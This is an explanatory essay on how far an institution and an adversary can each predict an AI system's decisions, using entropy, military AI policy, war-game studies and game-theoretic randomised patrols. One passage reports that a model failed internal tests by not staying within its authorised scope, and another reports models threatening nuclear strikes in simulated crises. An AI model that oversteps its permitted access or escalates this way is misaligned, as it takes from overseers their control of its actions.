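# Reliable to its owner, unpredictable to an opponent: two kinds of predictability in delegated AI decisions

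## What it means to be predictable to one observer and not to another

A town has four sectors and one police car to patrol them at night. Each morning the police chief's software picks a sector at random, with the same chance for each, and prints it on a sheet for the chief and the officer on duty. The chief then knows where the car will be at midnight. A burglar who has watched the town for a year and worked out that the four sectors come up equally often still has only a one in four chance of guessing the right one.

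Whether this patrol is predictable depends on who is predicting it. The car, the night and the rule are the same for both observers, but only the chief has the sheet of paper. Calling the patrol "unpredictable" is therefore incomplete without saying to whom.

Organisations now delegate many decisions to AI systems, such as which card payments to block, which containers to open at a port, and which response to put before a commander in a crisis. The deploying institution is the body that delegates these decisions and answers for them afterwards. Often there is also an adversary, a party that gains by anticipating the system's decisions or by steering them against the institution's interest. For example, a fraudster would like to know which payments go through, and a smuggler would like to know which containers stay shut.

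Internal predictability is how well the institution can foresee the system's decisions given everything the institution knows, and external predictability is how well the adversary can foresee them given everything the adversary knows. Writers on military AI tend to use one word for both and usually mean the internal kind. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, sums up the common demand that AI should do what we expect it to do, and for intelligible reasons. The "we" presumably includes the people who field the system but not the adversary.

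### The policy, the draw and the limits

An observer might predict the patrol's policy, its draw or its limits. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; here it gives every sector a probability of one quarter. The draw is the action chosen on one occasion, such as patrolling the north sector on Tuesday. The limits are the bounds within which every draw falls. The car stays inside the town and within ten minutes of the hospital, whichever sector is drawn.

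The burglar may know the policy and the limits but not the draw, while the chief knows all three. The town council never sees the sheet, but it approved a rule under which no draw can leave the hospital uncovered, and that may be all it needs. When institutions ask for predictable AI, much of what they want is to know the limits, which they can do without predicting any draw.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) formalises the difference. In its setup, an observer has watched an AI system act in one environment and wants to predict its choices in a changed one. The observer cannot see the system's internal model of the world, only which models would fit its behaviour so far. The system is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision by proving that it is worse than an available alternative under every model that fits. It is strongly predictable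 if the observer can rule out every decision except one. Both results assume that the system picks the decision its own model rates best. A system that sometimes fails to do so could still take a decision that the observer had ruled out.

A similar distinction appears in machine ethics. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, compose text by sampling from probabilities, and *Black Box Deployed* (2025) argues that strict predictability is technically unrealistic for them and would take away the flexibility that moral judgement needs. It proposes "broad predictability" instead, which lets outputs vary as long as they stay morally acceptable. This limits the range of outputs without requiring anyone to be able to predict the particular one, and it seems a sensible standard. The paper's argument that LLMs can meet it is weaker. It points to Proximal Policy Optimization, a training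 method that rewards good outputs while keeping the system close to a reference policy. But staying close to a reference policy only constrains probabilities, so it can make an unacceptable output rare without ruling it out, and an institution that needs a limit will want that output ruled out.

### Predictable, correct, reliable

A system can be perfectly predictable and still be wrong. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a set of Napoleonic war games with AI players in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Anyone who had noticed this pattern could have forecast the invasion with full confidence. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the model was reciting history. They also warn that repetition will not expose such a fault. A thousand runs of one model measure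 its behavior very precisely, but every run has the same bias.

The patrol is the reverse case. The burglar cannot predict which sector will be drawn, but every draw is correct because the chief would accept any of the four sectors on any night.

A reliable system keeps doing the job the institution gave it, within stated limits, across the conditions it will meet. An unreliable system can still be entirely predictable. If the patrol car's battery dies whenever the temperature drops below minus ten, the chief can check the forecast and borrow another car. Mechanical systems typically fail in this repeatable way, as *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) observes, whereas the failures of AI systems can depend on context and are hard to anticipate. Unreliability and internal unpredictability therefore tend to occur together in AI, which is probably why people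 use the words interchangeably.

Predictability and reliability call for different evidence. A year of foreseeable decisions in quiet conditions supports a claim of predictability only in those conditions. For reliability, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) asks for extensive validation across a wide range of scenarios and edge cases, including adversarial ones, because nobody can test a modern machine-learning system exhaustively. A reliable system has to keep working when an adversary acts against it.

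People can predict a system without being able to explain it. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers can use simpler autonomous weapons responsibly if they know when a weapon will function correctly and when it won't, and act on that knowledge. Knowing why it makes certain targeting decisions might help them learn faster, but explanations mainly serve the engineers who design and repair such systems. An opponent can also predict behavior without explaining it. A burglar who notices that the patrol car never leaves the station while the football is on doesn't need to know why the officer stays in.

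### Counting the uncertainty in bits

A measure of uncertainty can make statements such as "the chief can foresee the patrol and the burglar cannot" more exact. The usual measure is entropy, which comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. PFF's *Examining how to measure unpredictability in football* uses Shannon entropy to measure how unpredictable an American football team is to its opponent.

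Conditional entropy is the version that takes account of what an observer knows. In plain words, it is the average uncertainty about an action that remains for an observer with given information. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If A is the action and X is whatever the observer knows, then

H(A|X) = −Σₓ P(x) Σₐ P(a|x) log₂ P(a|x)

The inner sum measures how spread out the action probabilities are once the observer has learned a particular fact x. The outer sum averages this over every fact the observer might have learned, weighted by probability. H(A|I) is the institution's remaining uncertainty about the action given its information I, and H(A|E) is the adversary's given its information E. The lower the value, the more predictable the action is to that observer.

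For the patrol, the chief's information includes the random seed, the number from which the software generates its choice. Given the seed, one sector has probability 1 and the others 0, so H(A|I) = 0 bits because log₂ 1 = 0. The burglar assigns probability ¼ to each of the four sectors, so H(A|E) = −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits, the equivalent of two coin tosses. Without the seed, the chief would face the same 2 bits of uncertainty. The seed is a private key, meaning information that the institution holds and the adversary lacks.

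The same calculation applies to partial knowledge. Weak predictability guarantees only that an observer can rule out at least one sector, which leaves at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty. If the chief chooses the north with a probability of 70% and each of the other sectors with a probability of 10%, a burglar who knows this policy faces about 1.36 bits of uncertainty, and he will be right seven times in ten if he always guesses north.

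Conditional entropy is an average, so it can hide important differences between observers. Suppose a burglar has a radio scanner that reveals the car's sector on a random half of nights and fails on the rest. His conditional entropy is half of 0 plus half of 2, or 1 bit. Another burglar has a lookout who sees which way the car turns out of the station and can tell north or east from south or west, but not which of the two. That burglar also faces 1 bit. The burglar with the scanner is much more dangerous, because he can stay at home on the nights when it fails. The measure also treats every sector alike, even if all the jewellers are in the east.

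### Four combinations

Internal and external predictability both vary by degree. Dividing each into high and low gives four cases, and the same patrol car can illustrate all four.

| | The adversary can foresee the decision | The adversary cannot foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| **The institution can foresee it** | The chief prints the schedule in the local paper | The chief draws a sector at random and keeps the sheet private |
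| **The institution cannot foresee it** | The burglar has noticed that the car stays in on football nights, and the chief has not | The officer drives wherever the mood takes him |

A police chief may publish a patrol schedule because he wants everyone to know that a car stands outside the bank at closing time. But an institution facing an adversary will often want to draw its schedule at random and keep the result private, so that it can predict its own actions and the adversary can't.

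The moody officer may be unpredictable to burglars, but he is also unpredictable to the chief. His decisions are inconsistent, meaning that they differ in situations that call for the same decision. Such inconsistency is common in human judgement. Collins, in teaching material on noise in decisions, cites pathologists who judged the severity of the same biopsy results twice, with a correlation of only 0.63 between the two sets of judgements. When software developers estimated the effort for the same project on two occasions, their estimates differed by a median of 71%. The chief's random draw also changes the sector from night to night, but it is not inconsistent, because there was no reason for the car to cover the same sector on Tuesday as on Monday.

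The worst of the four cases for an institution is the one in which an adversary can predict its AI system but the institution cannot. An adversary can bring this about by studying the system. An article from the Atlantic Council reports that foresight programmes in the US Army and NATO have both named AI-based simulation of adversaries, including mapping their biases, as critical. League and Dawson expect the advantage to go to the party that better understands both its own decision-making apparatus and its adversary's, and they add that knowing which AI models an adversary uses may make its decisions easier to model. An institution that has studied its own system less closely than its opponent has may be in this position without knowing it.

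### When an adversary can predict better than the owner

The institution has one safeguard against this, and it is a theorem. Suppose that the chief knows everything the burglar knows and holds a private key K besides, so that I consists of E and K together. Then

H(A|I) = H(A|E,K) ≤ H(A|E)

On average, the chief's uncertainty cannot exceed the burglar's. To see why, fix what the burglar knows at some value e. His probability for an action is a weighted average of the probabilities he would hold if he also had the key:

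P(a|e) = Σₖ P(k|e) P(a|e,k)

The entropy of an average of several distributions is never lower than the average of their entropies. The difference between the two, H(A|E) − H(A|E,K), is the information the key carries about the action beyond what the burglar already knows. For the patrol, it is the full 2 bits. If the software ignored the seed and always sent the car north, the difference would be zero, even if the chief kept the seed secret. The difference also cannot exceed the burglar's uncertainty about the key. For example, a chief who tosses one coin to choose between two published schedules hides at most 1 bit.

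Extra knowledge makes an observer a better forecaster on average, but it can leave that observer less certain on a given night. Suppose the car goes north on nine nights in ten, and on the tenth roadworks close the way and the officer picks east or west at random, with equal probability. The chief knows about the roadworks but can't foresee the officer's choice, so his conditional entropy is 0.1 bits. The burglar knows only the long-run frequencies and faces about 0.57 bits. On the tenth night, though, the chief is evenly split between two sectors, while the burglar is 90% sure that the car will go north, which it doesn't.

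An adversary who predicts the system better than the institution does must therefore have something the institution lacks. It may simply be information, such as what a cousin in the police station passes on. With AI systems, the adversary often has such information already, because the adversary writes the input. A fraudster who writes a message to a bank's automated assistant knows what the assistant will read before the bank does. An adversary can also learn by testing the system. The burglar sat through a season of football nights, and the chief never looked. Similarly, someone who rents the commercial model that an institution uses can run it many thousands of times and keep the results.

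Differences in computing power also limit what the theorem shows, because conditional entropy assumes an observer who draws every conclusion the information allows, and real observers do not. A chief who has the sheet but has not read it has a conditional entropy of 0 bits, yet does not know where the car is. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to actions, and the loss each time is −log₂ of the probability given to the action that occurs. The average loss equals the conditional entropy plus a penalty for any difference between the forecasts and the true probabilities. If the chief guesses one quarter for each sector, the loss is 2 bits, all of it penalty. An institution that holds every parameter of a neural network is in much the same position. The parameters, the input and any random seed determine the output in principle, but *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*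 notes that small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output. An adversary with more machines can also search through more inputs.

### The argument over war games

For AI, the question has come up most sharply in war games where researchers have language models play governments in a simulated crisis. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found no reliably predictable pattern behind the models' escalation and called this unacceptable in high-stakes settings. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* reports that models gave substantively different advice on the same crisis, and urges caution about using them to inform military decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes LLM outputs as inherently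 unpredictable and argues that this threatens human control, though thorough evaluation can reduce the threat.

Unpredictability can be an advantage in conflict, because an opponent who cannot foresee a move cannot prepare for it. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) repeats the label "madman" for Google's Gemini, a reputation some statesmen have deliberately cultivated.

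The October 2024 text of the inconsistency paper does not answer this, because it never separates the commander's uncertainty from the enemy's. The abstracts on the NeurIPS and Stanford pages do not separate them either, though Stanford's covers more experiments, including some on the wording of prompts. Separating the two resolves much of the disagreement. The researchers are worried about the institution's uncertainty, H(A|I). Rivera and colleagues explain that without a pattern it is difficult to formulate countermeasures or restrictions on deployment. Their concern is that the institution does not know the system's limits. The reply is about the enemy's uncertainty, H(A|E). A government could accept both points and want a system with low H(A|I) and high H(A|E).

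Variation in a model's answers is not enough to make it predictable to the institution using it and unpredictable to an enemy. It also matters which action the observer is trying to predict. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that models threatened nuclear strikes in nearly every game. An enemy who knew only that percentage would have about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether the next such game would bring a threat, however much the wording of the threats varied. When the substance of the advice varies, this helps the institution against its enemy only if the institution holds a key to the variation, such as the random seed. An enemy who can rent the same model can estimate its policy about as well as the institution can, and if neither has the seed, both face the same uncertainty.

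## Why an institution needs to predict the system it delegates to

An institution that hands decisions to an AI system wants internal predictability because other units have to plan around the decisions and someone has to authorise the system beforehand. The law also ties responsibility to effects that people could foresee, and staff have to notice when the system goes wrong. Some of these needs require knowing the draw and others the policy, but quite often knowing the limits is enough.

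### Planning around the decision

Suppose the town buys a second patrol car, and the chief wants the two cars in different sectors. If the sergeant who places the second car has seen the sheet, the cars cover two sectors every night. If she knows only that each sector comes up with probability one quarter, she will duplicate the first car's sector one night in four on average, wherever she sends her own, and average coverage falls from 2 sectors to 1.75. Knowing the policy doesn't help her avoid this, because the right place for the second car depends on that night's draw.

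Other plans require much less prediction. A controller who has to keep helicopters away from an autonomous drone can reserve a block of airspace for it and route everything else around the block. The controller then needs to predict only that the drone will stay inside the block, not which path it will take. But without knowing the path, the controller has to keep the helicopters out of the whole block, including the parts the drone leaves empty.

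Units can also cope with an unpredictable decision by waiting for it, but AI tends to shorten the wait. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research on the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces to identify targets. Units such as the 18th Airborne Corps used it to cut the time they needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. When a decision takes minutes instead of hours, neighbouring units have less time to learn the draw and must know more in advance. (A secret shared among them can supply it without informing the enemy.)

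### Authorising the system

An institution authorises a system before the system has made any decisions, so it can approve only a policy or a set of limits. For weapons, the main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame, area and other constraints that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

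These requirements mostly set limits. A weapon could meet them even if its operator could not predict which of several permitted targets it would strike first. The directive also requires technology that "relevant personnel" can understand and audit and that is protected against tampering, so these clauses do not oblige the department to make the weapon predictable to outsiders.

For many autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve the project before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. This is sensible because evidence about how a system behaves goes out of date when the system or its surroundings change. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, also lists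 demonstrated reliability "under realistic conditions" in its summary of the directive's requirements.

The directive has gaps. It exempts some systems from senior review, including supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. It also doesn't apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons, which presumably leaves out much of the software that only advises commanders. A more basic problem, which Tan (2026) identifies in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, is that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An approval process that starts from that label will miss any system its users decline to call autonomous.

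In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive updated within 90 days. In August the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 version. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Its definitions don't mention prediction, but "as required" means little unless somebody has written down beforehand what the system should do and under which conditions.

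The memorandum also instructs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects the people who authorised the system, because a vendor's update may replace the policy they approved with one that nobody in the institution has tested.

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. People who delegate work to such a model don't usually need to predict each step, and would gain little from delegating if they could. But they do need to know that it will stay out of accounts and machines they haven't opened to it. Even a low failure rate produces many failures at scale, since a model that oversteps once in a thousand tasks will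 do so about a thousand times in a million.

### Holding someone responsible

The law of war requires commanders to forecast the effects of their attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. A commander has to make that comparison before the attack, with the information available then, and cannot make it if the weapon's effects are unforeseeable.

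Suppose a weapon may strike any one of three vehicles, two in an open field and one beside an occupied house. If the commander could justify even the strike beside the house, he only needs to know the limits. If he could not, he can tighten the limits to exclude that vehicle. If he leaves it in, he needs to know the policy, meaning the chance that the weapon will choose that vehicle, and he may still struggle to defend the attack if it does. He never needs to know which of the acceptable targets the weapon will pick.

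In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends ruling out unpredictable ones, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The focus on effects seems right, because a missile that varies its approach at random may be very hard for its target to predict even though everyone who launches it knows what it will hit and how large the explosion will be.

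Taddeo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, describe a "predictability problem" that covers correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones. They ask whether anyone could foresee an outcome when deploying the system. It is not enough that the outcome follows logically from how the system works. This fits how responsibility works, because a commander who could not have worked out an outcome did not foresee it, and if it was good he was lucky. But the standard would be too strict if applied to every individual action, as the town council's approval of the random patrol shows.

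Holland Michel's UN study distinguishes technical predictability, which is whether a system performs consistently with its past performance, from operational predictability, which is whether people can anticipate its particular actions in the field. A drone might complete 99 of every 100 searches, in testing and in service, while its operators still cannot say which room it will enter next. Technical predictability is close to knowing the system's policy, and operational predictability is close to knowing which action will be drawn from it. Holland Michel asks what level of predictability is appropriate for a given use, and the answer depends on which kind the use requires. For legal responsibility, it is usually sufficient to know the policy and the limits well enough to bound the harm.

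### Noticing an error

People can recognise an error only if they expected something else. Suppose the patrol software breaks and sends the car north every night. A chief who knows only the policy learns almost nothing from the first night, since working software would also choose north one time in four. After four nights north in a row he should be suspicious, because the chance of working software producing that run is (¼)⁴, or 1 in 256.

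If he can recompute each draw from the seed, he catches the fault whenever the sheet should have named another sector, which gives him a three in four chance on the first morning. If the car turns up in the next town, he can tell from the limits alone that something is wrong. So an institution that knows only the limits can detect gross failures, one that also knows the policy can detect a drift in behaviour after enough cases, and one that knows the draw can check each decision.

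All of this assumes that someone is monitoring the system. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials about ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress. Six officials said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. But staffing in the division that helps to teach the Pentagon's guidelines also suggests gaps in oversight. The division had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February.

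### The comparison with human subordinates

Commanders have always delegated to people whose decisions they can't foresee. A captain can give a lieutenant a platoon without being able to predict the lieutenant's next order. People are also often inconsistent, as the pathologists who disagreed with their own earlier judgements show. It can therefore seem arbitrary for armies to accept unpredictability from a lieutenant but not from a machine.

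The usual reply is that the captain and the lieutenant have shared training, that she knows his intent, and that she is accountable for what she does. Shared training lets him predict her by asking what he would do in her place, even in situations that neither has met before. He can't predict a language model this way, because it may write like a staff officer and still fail where no trained officer would, and testing can only partly make up for this. A model's errors can also be more widespread, since every copy has the same flaw, whereas a flaw in one lieutenant's judgement affects one platoon.

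When a plan breaks down, a lieutenant who knows that its purpose is to keep a bridge open can depart from her orders sensibly. Her captain may not be able to predict exactly what she will do, but he can be fairly sure that she won't blow the bridge up. An institution can give a model a statement of purpose too. The White House memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Whether those objectives still govern the model's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is an empirical question, and the reported tests of GPT-6.1 Astra are a reason not to assume that they do.

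Accountability gives the lieutenant a reason to stay within her orders when nobody is watching, because she may face a court martial if she doesn't. An institution cannot court-martial a model, and the commander remains responsible, as the memorandum also states, so he has more reason to want a predictable system.

The reply explains why an army can do without predicting a lieutenant's decisions, since it has other grounds for confidence that she will stay within her limits. It does not prove that trained and accountable people do so. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The reply therefore does not justify holding machines to a higher standard in general.

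An institution has reason to ask for different evidence about a model than about a lieutenant, because most of the grounds for trusting a lieutenant are missing for a model. If a tested system oversteps its authority less often than trained crews do in the same conditions, its unpredictability alone is a weak reason to refuse it.

Armies also delegate to dogs, which have no officer training and cannot be court-martialed. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people at first treat opaque autonomous systems much as handlers treat dogs, with the handlers clearly responsible for the outcome. He expects any system that adapts to its surroundings with incomplete knowledge to remain somewhat unpredictable. The analogy shows that delegation can work without the lieutenant's kind of accountability. But a handler gets to know a particular dog over years, and an institution has little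 chance to get to know a model that its vendor replaces every few months.

Wood also warns against treating trust as a single scale. A targeting system might find and hit vehicles very reliably without checking for civilians nearby, while one that holds fire near civilians would complete fewer strikes. The second system looks unreliable only if the institution has defined the job as striking, and it is the more reliable of the two if the job includes sparing civilians.

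The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. He objected that current frontier AI was not reliable enough to power them, and that without proper oversight nobody could rely on them to show the judgement of professional troops. The reliability objection concerns present systems, so better evidence could remove it.

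The government has its own predictability argument. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend. A commander who can't foresee whether a supplier will permit an operation will have trouble planning it, however reliable the model is. A headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported that an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Such a ruling would not settle whether the models are reliable enough for the weapons in question.

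### Whether a human reviewer can make up for an unreliable adviser

Institutions often answer doubts about reliability by having a person check the system's advice. But that person may rely on the advice too much, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject good advice, which they call algorithm aversion. Governments know about automation bias. The May 2025 provisional text from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which Kahn and colleagues quote, includes a directive to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

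Some arithmetic shows how both mistakes matter. Take a yes-or-no decision in which the system is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer catches a share c of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly overturns a share f of the right ones. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The reviewer improves on the system only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. If the system is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches half the errors, review helps as long as the reviewer overturns fewer than about 1 in 18 correct recommendations. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the figure is about 1 in 200. The catch rate will probably fall below half, too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

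Kahn and colleagues ran their own experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, randomly right or wrong, and participants could keep or change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested.

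Cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds with advice, and the public in 23%. Elsewhere the paper gives lower averages, 6.5% and 11.6%, but in both cases the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. By the lower figures, cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was "extensively tested" and in 4.6% when it was not, while whether the adviser was human made almost no difference. The public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and that military education may be part of the reason, though they do not claim to have proved it.

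The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who can identify the aircraft themselves have less use for advice, so skill, rather than a better attitude to algorithms, may explain some of the difference in switching.

The cadets responded reasonably to the "extensively tested" label, as most people would want an officer to do. But the experimenters randomised whether the advice was right, so advisers with the label were no more accurate than those without it. In service, a reviewer would get the same kind of assurance from the institution's own testing. If that testing missed a fault, a reviewer with well-calibrated trust in it could let the fault through.

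A reviewer also needs some way to check the advice. In some of the harder rounds, the experimenters completely hid one of the identifying features, so participants could no longer verify the advice by looking. Real institutions are likely to want advice most in cases like these. A person with skill and independent evidence can partly compensate for an unreliable adviser, but requiring someone to sign off on a decision doesn't give them either.

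Participants in the experiment committed to an answer before they saw the advice, an advantage that a reviewer may not have in practice. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But someone who first learns of an action when the machine proposes or begins it has no earlier answer to compare it with, and the West Point results give little indication of how well that person would do.

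## Choosing at random under a policy the opponent knows

A fixed rule is the easiest policy for an institution to plan around, authorise and check, but an adversary can learn it. Choosing at random makes the system harder to anticipate. The institution still has to decide how likely each action should be, and equal probabilities are often a bad choice. Game theory offers a way to calculate better ones. It also shows that in many conflicts an adversary who knows these probabilities gains nothing from them, as long as the result of each draw stays secret.

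### One guard and two gates

A warehouse has two gates and one guard, who can stand at only one of them each night. An attacker picks a gate without seeing where the guard is. If he finds the first gate unguarded, he takes goods worth 3, and if he finds the second unguarded, he takes goods worth 1. If he meets the guard, he gets nothing. The warehouse loses whatever he gains, so this is a zero-sum game.

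If the guard always stands at the first gate, an attacker who knows this uses the second and takes 1 every time. If the guard always stands at the second, the attacker takes 3. The warehouse therefore loses 1 a night under the best fixed policy.

The guard can do better with a mixed strategy, which is a policy that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability that the guard stands at the first gate. The attacker can then expect to take

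first gate: 3 × (1 − p)

second gate: 1 × p

and he goes wherever the figure is higher. Raising p makes the first gate less attractive and the second more so. The higher of the two figures is as low as it can be when they are equal, which happens at p = 3/4. Each gate is then worth 0.75 to him, and he cannot improve on that by choosing between them in any way.

A fair coin does much worse. At p = 1/2, the first gate is worth 1.5 to the attacker and the second only 0.5, so he always attacks the first.

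| Policy | Attacker's uncertainty about the guard | Expected loss | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first gate | 0 bits | 1 | 0.25 |
| First gate with probability 3/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.75 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1 bit | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Always the second gate | 0 bits | 3 | 2.25 |

Exploitability is how much more an opponent who responds as well as possible can gain against a policy than against the best policy available. The coin is the most random policy in the table, but a guard who follows it loses more than one who never leaves the first gate. The attacker can't tell where the coin will send the guard on a given night, but he doesn't need to, because the valuable gate is unguarded half the time.

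If the gates are worth a and b, with a the larger, the best policy guards the first gate with probability a/(a + b) and loses ab/(a + b) on average. Flipping a fair coin loses a/2 on average and always guarding the first gate loses b, so the coin is worse when the first gate is worth more than twice as much as the second. With gates worth 3 and 2, the best policy loses 1.2 on average, the coin 1.5, and always guarding the first gate 2.

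### The minimax theorem

The attacker can also randomise. Suppose he goes to the first gate one night in four and to the second on the other three. His expected gain is ¾ × 1 = 0.75 if the guard is at the first gate, and ¼ × 3 = 0.75 if the guard is at the second. So he can secure an expected gain of 0.75 whatever the guard does, and the guard can prevent him from expecting more. He spends most nights at the less valuable gate because the guard is usually at the more valuable one.

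The two figures match in every zero-sum game between two players with finitely many actions. This is the minimax theorem, which von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved in the work that many people treat as the start of game theory. If x is the guard's mixed strategy, y is the attacker's and L(x, y) is the expected loss, then

minₓ maxᵧ L(x, y) = maxᵧ minₓ L(x, y)

On the left, the guard has to reveal a policy first and the attacker responds to it. On the right, the attacker goes first. If both had to name a single gate, the order would matter, because the guard would lose 1 by going first, while an attacker who went first would be met by the guard and gain nothing. With mixed strategies, the order makes no difference, so an attacker who has read the guard's policy does no better than one who hasn't, as long as that policy is the guard's best one.

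An attacker who learns each evening where the guard will stand goes to the other gate and takes ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5 on average. That is twice the 0.75 he takes when he knows only the policy, and more than the 1 he takes when the guard never leaves the first gate. If he learns the draw on a share r of nights, the average loss is 0.75 + 0.75r, which exceeds 1 when r exceeds one third. A warehouse whose draws leak more often than that should keep the guard at the first gate.

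All these figures are averages over many nights. If a warehouse could absorb any number of losses at the second gate but would go bankrupt after one at the first, then 3 is too low a value for the first gate. If that value were 9, the best policy would be to guard the first gate nine nights in ten.

### Letting the opponent study the policy first

Many attackers watch before they act. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower studies it and then responds. Committing first can help the leader when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed.

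In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues give a small example in which the leader chooses A or B and the follower chooses C or D. Each cell shows the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both move at once, the leader plays A, because A gives the leader more than B whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays C, so the leader gets 2. If instead the leader can commit to B, the follower does best with D and the leader gets 3. The leader does better still by committing to toss a fair coin between A and B. The follower then expects 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so he plays D, and the leader averages 3.5.

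The leader can do even better than the coin. The follower prefers D as long as the leader plays A with a probability below two thirds, and the leader's payoff rises with that probability, so she should play A with a probability just under two thirds, which earns her nearly 3.67. At exactly two thirds the follower is indifferent, and analysts usually assume that he picks the reply the leader prefers. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) defend this assumption in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, arguing that the leader can often induce that reply by shifting her probabilities very slightly.

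The leader has to be able to keep her word. Once the follower has settled on D, the leader would like to play A every time and get 4, but a follower who expects this will go back to C. Software that draws actions with fixed probabilities could make the promise more believable, if outsiders can check that the institution runs it unchanged.

Committing to a single action can be worse than not committing. Jain and colleagues point out that it guarantees a loss in rock, paper, scissors. Committing to a mixed strategy is safer. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) analysed finite two-player games in which the leader commits to a mixed strategy and the follower always chooses a best reply. They proved that the leader's set of equilibrium payoffs is at least as high as in the same game played simultaneously. The comparison is between sets because a game can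 have several equilibria, so the result does not mean that every outcome with commitment beats every outcome without it. Most of the conclusions fail with three or more players.

Under those conditions, an institution can open its policy to inspection and keep only the draw secret. Auditors can read the probabilities, a council can approve them, and a court can examine them after something goes wrong. The institution need not worry about a leak to the adversary, because it chose the probabilities on the assumption that he knows them. If the draws are independent, it can also publish last night's draw, which carries no information about tonight's. Much of the apparent conflict between accountability and surprise goes away, because only the current draw has to stay secret, and only until morning.

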